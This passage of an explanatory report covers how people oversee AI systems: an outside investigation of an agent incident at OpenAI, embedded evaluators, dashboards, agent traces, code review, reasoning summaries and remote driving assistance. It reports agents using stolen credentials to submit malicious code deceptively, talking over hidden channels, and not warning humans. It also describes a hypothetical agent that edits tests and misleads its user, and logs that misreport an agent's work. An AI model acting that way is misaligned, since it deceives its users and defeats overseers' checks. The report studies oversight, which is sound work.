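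Some of the errors the investigators caught were serious. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

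The investigators made this worse by choosing GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst, an OpenAI model that had produced about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but say they might have missed some. A model from another developer might have shared fewer biases with the agents, but OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's system its raw transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues still defend using AI, because they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without it. That seems right for an incident of this size, but the method supports some conclusions better than others. Investigators can look up an entry that an analysis agent quotes, but if the agent reports that no agent ever did something, they can check this only by searching the records again.

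### Details that could not leave the building

Wijk and colleagues wrote much of their report after leaving OpenAI's premises, where they could no longer open the transcripts. Some footnotes show the resulting gaps. The investigators could say only which agent had probably given an order that another agent followed, and they lost track of which agent had written a piece of reasoning they quote. They pieced one message together from two fragments, and they could not confirm whether an agent had gone through with an experiment it had volunteered for.

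None of these gaps affects the main findings. Still, a reviewer could avoid most of them if, before she leaves, she records the run, the position in the transcript and the exact text of every passage she might use. It would also help to arrange a short return visit, or for a member of staff to look up specific entries while she is writing.

OpenAI also controlled what the public could read. Under the terms agreed at the start, it could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the internal model.

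To deal with this, the investigators state at the top of the report that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is more useful than a page of black bars because readers learn whether the missing material matters, though they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

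### How complete the records were

The investigators used the larger set of transcripts to test how much of the agents' activity they had. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. The investigators believe it identified the right agent for 6 more, which leaves 1 with no known author.

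Their table does not quite match these figures. It lists seven messages with an agent but no exact action, so its rows add up to 101. One message, which a background script posted after its agent's transcript had ended, fits two of the rows, so they may have counted it twice. The difference is too small to change the conclusions.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty about the rest of the board. A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range. Its lower end is the true share at which a result this high or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the share at which a result this low or lower would be equally rare. Applied to the figures in the text, this gives:

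- exact action found, 93 of 100: about 86% to 97%
- agent found, 99 of 100: about 94.6% to nearly 100%

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a fair reading of 99 out of 100, but the sample alone does not rule out a figure slightly below 95%. Many transcripts lack some of the agent's actions, so they conclude that the dataset contains a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The true figure for that share could be as low as 86%.

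The investigators had a second estimate for part of this gap. Technical resets had wiped some of the agents' recent history, and a calculation based on the length of these resets put the loss at 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. The investigators believed this was too high and settled on 3–4%, which agrees with the message test. But OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so outside readers cannot check it.

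The test also measures the share of messages, which can differ a lot from the share of agents, so it can easily miss a gap in the records of agents that posted little. If the dataset lacked 100 agents that had posted one message each, their messages would make up about 0.16% of the roughly 63,000 total, and a random sample of 100 messages would have only about a 15% chance of including even one of them.

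Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the same software system. If so, the investigators could read the action behind at least about 88% of those messages (0.95 × 0.93), even if their transcripts were missing every message sent elsewhere in that system. Neither figure includes the files that some agents exchanged through outside services.

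An earlier version of the test shows how much the result can depend on the search. With only 285 transcripts, the investigators traced 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their authors. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 48%, which is too wide to be much use. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced 6 of the same 15. A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so it doesn't account for authors that a search misses. In a larger check, OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages, which gives an interval of roughly 20% to 30%. OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30% allowed for authors that its search had missed.

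### What a small sample misses

Even with complete records, a reviewer may have time to read only a few of them. If a share p of all runs shows some behaviour, the chance that n randomly chosen runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 divided by p when the behaviour is rare.

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs |
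|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 96% |
| 5% | 59 | 79% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3% |

A reviewer who reads 30 random transcripts and finds nothing can rule out only behaviour that appears in about 10% of runs or more. To rule out behaviour that appears in 1% of runs, she would need to read 299 transcripts and find nothing.

During their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators had an AI agent check between 10 and 30 transcripts for several kinds of behaviour. Later they scanned all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. In one scan, they looked for agents that had considered warning a human about the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six real examples, and none of those agents warned anyone. If each example came from a different transcript, a random sample of 30 would have had only a 7% to 13% chance of including one. A reviewer with such a sample would probably have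 concluded that no agent had considered warning anyone.

The formula assumes that the reader recognises the behaviour every time it appears. If she notices it only half the time, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts requires a sample of 598 instead of 299.

The formula also assumes that the transcripts are a random sample from the period the reviewer wants to judge. She can learn little about the week of an attack from a thousand transcripts from a quiet week. The formula does not apply to transcripts that a developer has selected, however many there are, because the selection may have left out the cases she is looking for.

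Searching all the logs is much more efficient when the reviewer knows what to look for, but often she doesn't. At OpenAI, a scan for agents trying to delete messages revealed a communication channel that a scan for hidden communication had missed. It makes sense to combine targeted searches with a random sample, mainly to discover what the searches should have included.

### Where the pledges to embed evaluators stand

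Wijk and colleagues had six days and had to ask for each dataset. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had given one organisation nearly that level of access, and OpenAI had announced a narrower programme.

On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. Reuters also reports that METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what they contain. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch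 report, adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
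- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. OpenAI says the assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each firm's work. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce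 will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's terms for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo may speak with. Transluce can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its criticism with some care, but these restrictions come from the published terms.

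Contact with staff is the most disputed restriction. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

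The restriction matters because reviewers can learn from staff which records exist, and they can't ask for a log they don't know about. Wijk and colleagues used their conversations with staff partly to learn how OpenAI had built the datasets. An approved list still allows such conversations, but it lets the company decide who takes part.

Staff may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle who is right. But one of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may hear less from staff, regardless of what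 the written terms allow.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks well of the assessors, but concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that it does not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. His conclusion is hard to dispute on the terms announced so far. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later agreements may go further.

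OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who evaluates them. Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in its talks. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

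## Reading dashboards, traces and summaries

Even a reviewer with an employee's login cannot read everything an AI system did. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading at OpenAI to AI agents. A company whose software makes thousands of decisions a day usually watches a dashboard, and its staff open single cases only when a figure looks wrong. They then see a trace, the part of the transcript the interface displays, or a summary of it. Dashboards, traces and summaries all save time by leaving things out, and the reviewer needs to know what is missing.

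### How a dashboard can hide a failing clinic

Suppose a company's AI system decides how soon patients at 50 clinics should see a doctor. For each decision, the software stores a few fields, such as the time, the clinic, the assigned waiting time and whether a nurse later marked the decision as wrong. What the patient wrote does not fit into these fields, so it never reaches the dashboard.

The software then counts each day's errors. A daily count does not show whether 12 errors came hours apart or all within ten minutes of an update. Dividing the count by the number of decisions gives an error rate, which leaves out how many decisions it covers. Averaging over all the clinics removes the information about where the errors happened. An alert shows only whether the rate has crossed a threshold, so a rate that stays just below it for a month triggers no alert.

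Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 200 at each clinic, and normally gets 2% wrong. At one clinic the error rate jumps to 20%, perhaps because staff there started using a new form. The overall rate becomes

(9,800 × 0.02 + 200 × 0.20) / 10,000 = 2.36%

Whether anyone notices a change in the error rate depends on how much the rate varies by chance from day to day. If errors occur independently, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal error rate and n is the number of decisions per day.

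| | All clinics | The failing clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 10,000 | 200 |
| Average errors per day, before and after | 200, then 236 | 4, then 40 |
| Error rate, before and after | 2%, then 2.36% | 2%, then 20% |
| Standard deviation of the daily rate | 0.14 percentage points | 0.99 percentage points |
| Size of the rise in standard deviations | 2.6 | 18 |

The fault is clear on the clinic's own chart, but on the overall chart it could be mistaken for an ordinary bad day. The same is true of any small group. If the group makes up a share w of all decisions, averaging over all of them multiplies the size of its fault by w and the noise by √w. The fault's size relative to the noise is therefore multiplied by √w, which here is √0.02, or about a seventh.

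The overall chart would eventually show the rise, which amounts to nearly seven standard deviations over a week, but by then the clinic would have made about 250 extra errors. Real error rates also vary with the weekday and the season, which makes a small rise harder to see than in this calculation.

Breaking the figures down by clinic produces more false alarms, because there are 50 charts instead of one. If the company sets every alert at three standard deviations above normal, the overall alert fires by chance less than once a year, but it would catch the failing clinic on only about one day in three. Each clinic's alert fires at 10 or more errors. A healthy clinic reaches that number on about 0.75% of days, so the 50 clinics together produce a false alarm about every three days.

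Raising the clinics' threshold to 15 errors cuts this to one false alarm every three or four years, and the alert would still catch the failing clinic almost every day. But a clinic whose error rate rose only to 5% would trigger an alert on fewer than one day in ten, compared with more than half of days at the lower threshold. Somebody has to decide how small a fault the alert should catch, since catching smaller faults means more false alarms. Further breakdowns by age, language or device make this choice harder because they create more groups with fewer decisions in each.

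Practitioners describe similar problems in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which draws on seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run machine learning systems, mostly in finance and online retail. In four of the groups, teams tracked figures separately for each segment, such as a country or type of customer. One team found more false positives in some segments and more false negatives in others, errors that can partly cancel out in an average. Every segment had changed, which pointed to a fault inside the system. The cause was an outage in a service the system depended on.

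Participants in two groups complained about false alarms from extensive monitoring. One team reduced them by acting only when several signals changed at once, so it probably reacts late, or not at all, to a fault that affects only one signal.

The clinic example also assumes that a nurse marks errors on the same day. In practice, the true outcome often arrives late or never, and teams in six of the seven groups watched the model's predictions instead. But a system that still rates 5% of patients as urgent looks normal on a chart of its predictions, even if it has started picking the wrong 5%.

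When a figure looks wrong, the reviewer needs to see the cases behind it. If she can click on the clinic's 40 errors, she may see at once that they all involve the new form. According to Leest and colleagues, one team without such help spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting. Another took a few months to discover that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. A team with an automatic diagram of its data flow quickly found the filter that had reduced its sample size. Teams often recorded software versions and settings, but their tools did not link those records to the charts.

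Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners. About 40% said that finding and fixing a fault took three days or more. Only a third answered a question about the difficulties of monitoring, and their complaints included false alarms, the work of setting thresholds, and dashboards that overwhelm their users.

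Both studies rely on what practitioners said about their own work. They are good evidence that teams want breakdowns and links, but neither measured how many more faults people catch with them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written by Rao, Keller and colleagues for NIST, the US standards agency, lists the gaps in current monitoring. It also draws on workshops with practitioners, as well as a literature review.

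### Checking a web agent's work

A reviewer who opens a single case has to judge whether the agent did what the user wanted. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

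In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any point. Of the attempts that ran to the end, one of nine went wrong when the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten when it had to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and ten of twelve when it had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant needed to check the cart, not read the log more carefully. In six runs of the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

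Participants also found the trace long and repetitive. The second study therefore tried three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- The citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick for each requirement met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

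Participants reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also say they had too little information to decide, and the researchers accepted that response as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Accuracy overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 57% | 391 s |
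| Citation | 52% | 83% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 77% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it did them. An agent can visit the right website, open the right page and still copy the wrong price. The specification drew attention to the result and, as one participant pointed out, to what the agent had failed to find. However, some participants felt lost without the sequence of steps. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display.

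This ranking is tentative. Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. When the agent was wrong, 9 of 23 judgements were right with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the specification, a difference of only six.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Participants could click on a requirement to jump to the relevant text and screenshot, and symbols showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it open. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

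The results come as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with the new interface − average with the old one) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the individual results, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the ratio. For example, participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, which becomes −0.65 after multiplying by J. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

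| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to spot a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface but were not meaningfully more accurate. The published averages imply that they spotted 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected two right answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

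The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. A requirement received a tick whenever the agent claimed in the trace to have met it, even if the claim was false, but to a reader the tick looks like independent confirmation. In the pizza order, such a display would have ticked off all three items.

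The study had too few participants to establish any of these effects firmly. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. Both comparisons also include only people who gave a particular answer, so differences between tasks or participants may have contributed to the effects.

### Why generic checks miss silent defects

A coding agent can offer reviewers code that passes automatic checks, which can look more objective than a trace. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how far people look beyond those checks. They gave 36 participants with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the checks missed in two, and visibly failed the checks in two. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee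 correct code.

Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had tried to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each attempt to see how far it got.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
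|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all of these stages. The largest loss came from 23 cases in which they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.

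Such checks often fail because a test can reveal a defect only if correct and faulty code give different results for the same input. One task was to add up members' charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The table uses invented amounts.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| One charge of $60 | $60 | $60 |
| One cancelled charge of $60 | $0 | $0 |
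| A charge of $60 and a refund of $60 | $0 | $60 |

A participant would learn nothing about refunds from the first test, however often she ran it. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought, but both versions of the code handle it correctly. To think of the refund test, she has to notice that the task mentions refunds and wonder whether the code subtracts them. She could also find the fault by reading the code. If she asks the agent for a general check, the agent chooses which risks to check, and it has just overlooked this one.

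Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, the highest number for any task. Only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00. Yet average confidence was above 4 out of 5 in both tasks.

Skill at the task mattered more than experience with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while people who often used agents did no better than people who rarely used them. An operator choosing reviewers should therefore probably look first for people who are skilled at the task.

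How busy those reviewers look is a poor measure of how well they review. Participants who fixed a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had performed. In the second round, more of them chose tests that revealed the defects and understood the results, though they were no more likely to check. Because everyone received this feedback, its effect is hard to separate from that of practice.

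A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that vigilance fades this quickly. If it does, reviewers may need regular reminders, such as seeded failures, which are known faults placed among the cases they review.

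Real reviewers could do better or worse than these participants. They may know the code and its purpose much better. But two-thirds of the programs in the study contained a defect, and it is probably harder to stay alert when nearly everything is correct.

### Summaries and the model's own reasoning

Reviewers who turn to an agent's chain of thought to learn why it acted as it did will often get only a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary users saw, and that one summary covered only remarks on formatting the answer, leaving out all the mathematics.

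Some shortening of a model's raw reasoning is welcome. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is longer and more verbose than summaries of it. The summariser was told to give key events and outcomes in fewer than 100 words. A summariser with such an instruction will tend to drop hesitations, dead ends and options that the model considered and rejected, which may be the most important parts for a reviewer.

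Suppose an agent fails to repair a program. It writes in its reasoning that it could change the test instead, that the user is unlikely to look at the test file, and that it will describe the change as tidying up. The summary reads: "The agent updated the test file and confirmed that all tests pass." This is true, but it doesn't tell the reviewer that the agent had given up on the repair, expected nobody to notice, and planned to mislead the user.

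A summary can change the order of the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that in 9 of 18 mathematics problems, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. A summary that puts the derivation first would hide this. Summaries also lose exact wording, so a reviewer cannot search for a phrase that the summariser has replaced. The summariser can make mistakes too, as some of the AI analysts at OpenAI did.

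Reading the raw reasoning avoids the summariser's errors, but the reasoning itself can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The model's internal calculations produce both the written reasoning and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the written steps determined the answer. The model may have settled on an answer early and then written a justification, or relied on a cue that it never mentions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) deals with the related problem that a correct answer can come with invalid reasoning, using grade-school mathematics, where the written steps can be verified.

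A reviewer who can run the model again can test a stated reason. If an agent writes that it refused a refund because the receipt was missing, she can add the receipt and repeat the request several times, since the same request can produce different answers. If the agent still refuses about as often, the missing receipt probably did not cause the refusal. If she cannot run the model, she can compare the reasoning with evidence that the agent did not write, such as the shop's record of the refund.

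Raw reasoning is still worth having, because if an agent writes that it intends to hide something, the reviewer has a strong reason to investigate. Finding no such statement is much weaker evidence that the agent was honest.

### What designers have tested

A full trace preserves more evidence than a summary, but it can be so long that people skim it or miss the line that matters. A summary is quick to read but can hide an error in how the agent carried out a step. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, so reviewers often can't read everything.

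A sensible compromise is to keep the full trace and add a guide to it, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did in their last study. Their result suggests that a guide can save time without helping people find more errors, at least when it repeats the agent's own claims. The researchers wrote the guide by hand, and software that wrote one could add its own mistakes.

Other designs have had less testing. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that turns an agent's stream of text into separate browser screens for reviewing e-mails, plans, code and other work. A user can open these screens on a phone while the agent runs on a remote server. When a long session forces the agent to condense its history, the user can correct the summary before the tool saves it. Zhuang and colleagues say that these automatic summaries often omit things users need. They demonstrated the tool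 in three walkthroughs but did not run a controlled user study.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend building in pauses that make reviewers think, training them to recognise fatigue, and rotating them. They base these ideas on earlier automation research and have not tested them on people who oversee AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a coding tool should show which requirements the passing checks don't test. This would address the main failure they found in their study, but they have not tried it either.

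| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Dashboard figures broken down by group | The statistical advantage is clear, and teams in four of seven focus groups used breakdowns. Neither practitioner study measured how many more faults people caught. |
| Links from figures to data and settings | Practitioners report faster diagnosis. |
| Specification instead of a flowchart | 12 people were more accurate with it, but each display had different tasks. |
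| Specification linked to the full trace | 12 people spotted errors faster but found no more of them, and were more confident when they missed one. |
| Feedback on missed defects | 36 people did better afterwards, with no comparison group. |
| Separate review screens for different kinds of work | Demonstrations only |
| Display of requirements that the checks leave untested | Proposed |
| Deliberate pauses, fatigue training and rotation for people overseeing agents | Proposed |

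None of the user studies tested software that compares an agent's claims with independent evidence. For the pizza order, a short program could have read the number of items in the cart and warned the participant that the number did not match the log. Such software could check only some claims, but it would leave people more time for questions that need judgement, such as whether an estimated aquarium price is good enough.

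## Judging a live situation through cameras and prompts

Reviewers in the last web agent study had about five minutes per answer and could scroll back through the trace. A person remotely helping a driverless car has a few seconds, and the car may act on the answer before anyone can check it.

### What the distant person has to work with

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person controls the vehicle's movements. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about both. The published replies include Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from a driverless truck company, and a letter from Waymo. Markey's office published his findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

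Nearly all the companies said their staff only advise. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

A remote assistant typically works from camera pictures, a map and a question worded by the car's software. At Waymo, the software sends a request when the car encounters something ambiguous, and the system assigns it to a free assistant (Waymo's term is "agent") with the right certification. The assistant answers, the software decides whether to use the answer, and the assistant returns to a general pool. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, this takes seconds on average.

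Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, so nobody can watch each car continuously, and Waymo doesn't ask them to. A waiting car also keeps using its own information, as Waymo (2024) explained. It settles the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The answers that matter therefore come from cases that the software could not settle within seconds, which are probably harder than average. An error rate calculated over all requests could make the assistants look more reliable than they are on these cases.

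### What the assistant loses

A camera shows only what lies within its angle of view, and a wider angle makes everything in the picture smaller. For an object near the centre of an ordinary lens,

width in pixels = f × s / d

where s is the object's real width, d is its distance, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose a camera produces pictures 1,920 pixels wide, and a school bus 30 metres away has a stop sign 45 cm across. With a 90° view, f is 960 and the sign is about 14 pixels wide. With a 30° view, f is about 3,580 and the sign is 54 pixels wide, but the assistant loses most of the street. If a weak connection forces the software to shrink the wide picture to 480 pixels, the sign is under 4 pixels wide, too small to recognise by its shape.

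Flashing lights cause a similar problem with timing. If a light is on for a fifth of each cycle, a still picture will show it dark four times out of five. A clip lasting a full cycle would show the flash if the frame rate is high enough.

Companies report delay more often than any other loss. The table shows how long information takes to travel one way and how far a car going 35 mph moves in that time.

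| Company | One-way delay | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 ms | 1.6–2.2 m |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.1 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 3.9 m |
| Motional, vehicle to assistant | 300 ms | 4.7 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 5.2 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 7.8 m |

Waymo's delay figures are medians, and Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. Senator Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a delay of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. The office adds that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, so the best-known figure, 300 ms, is for remote driving, a different task.

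Waymo argues that delay matters much less when the car drives itself, because the software handles braking and evasion. This is convincing for collisions, but an answer can also go out of date, and the time a person takes to look and decide then matters far more than the network delay. Suppose the signals on a stopped bus change at random, on average once every 30 seconds. The chance that they have changed after t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 0.8% after a quarter of a second and 15% after five seconds. An assistant in the Philippines may therefore give more up-to-date advice than a slower one in Michigan.

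The assistant may also get no sound, in which case she cannot hear a siren, a horn or a bus driver shouting. In its reply to the senator, Zoox mentions both visual and audio information, so at least one company seems to provide sound.

The assistant usually joins after the situation has begun. A person at the kerb might have seen a bus slow down, switch on its lights and open its door, but an assistant from a general pool sees a stationary bus and has to infer the rest.

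Finally, a prompt can omit the consequences of the answer. A remote assistant might accept a small doubt when labelling a picture but not when sending a car past children, yet the two tasks can look alike in a prompt. Prompts for approval add another risk, because someone short of time may find it easier to accept a proposal than to replace it. May Mobility's assistants, for example, can suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes.

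### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident. It was light and the weather was clear. The bus's red lights were strobing and two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus.

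An empty Waymo approaching from the other direction in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the left westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash. Five of them had human drivers, assuming the Waymo was the only driverless vehicle.

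The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not determined the probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against anticipating its analysis. Still, the public facts make some explanations less plausible than others.

| Possible reason for the "No" | In its favour | Against it, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
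| The assistant could not see the signals | The first three vehicles passed between the Waymo and the bus, and a stop sign can look small on a screen. | It was a clear morning, and those vehicles may have gone by the time she looked. |
| The picture was out of date | Senator Markey's office raises the possibility of a slow connection. | The signals were already on when the car stopped, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the answer. A frozen or much older picture might. |
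| The question was unclear | It asks two things at once and does not mention the stop arms. | The NTSB has not published the assistant's account. |
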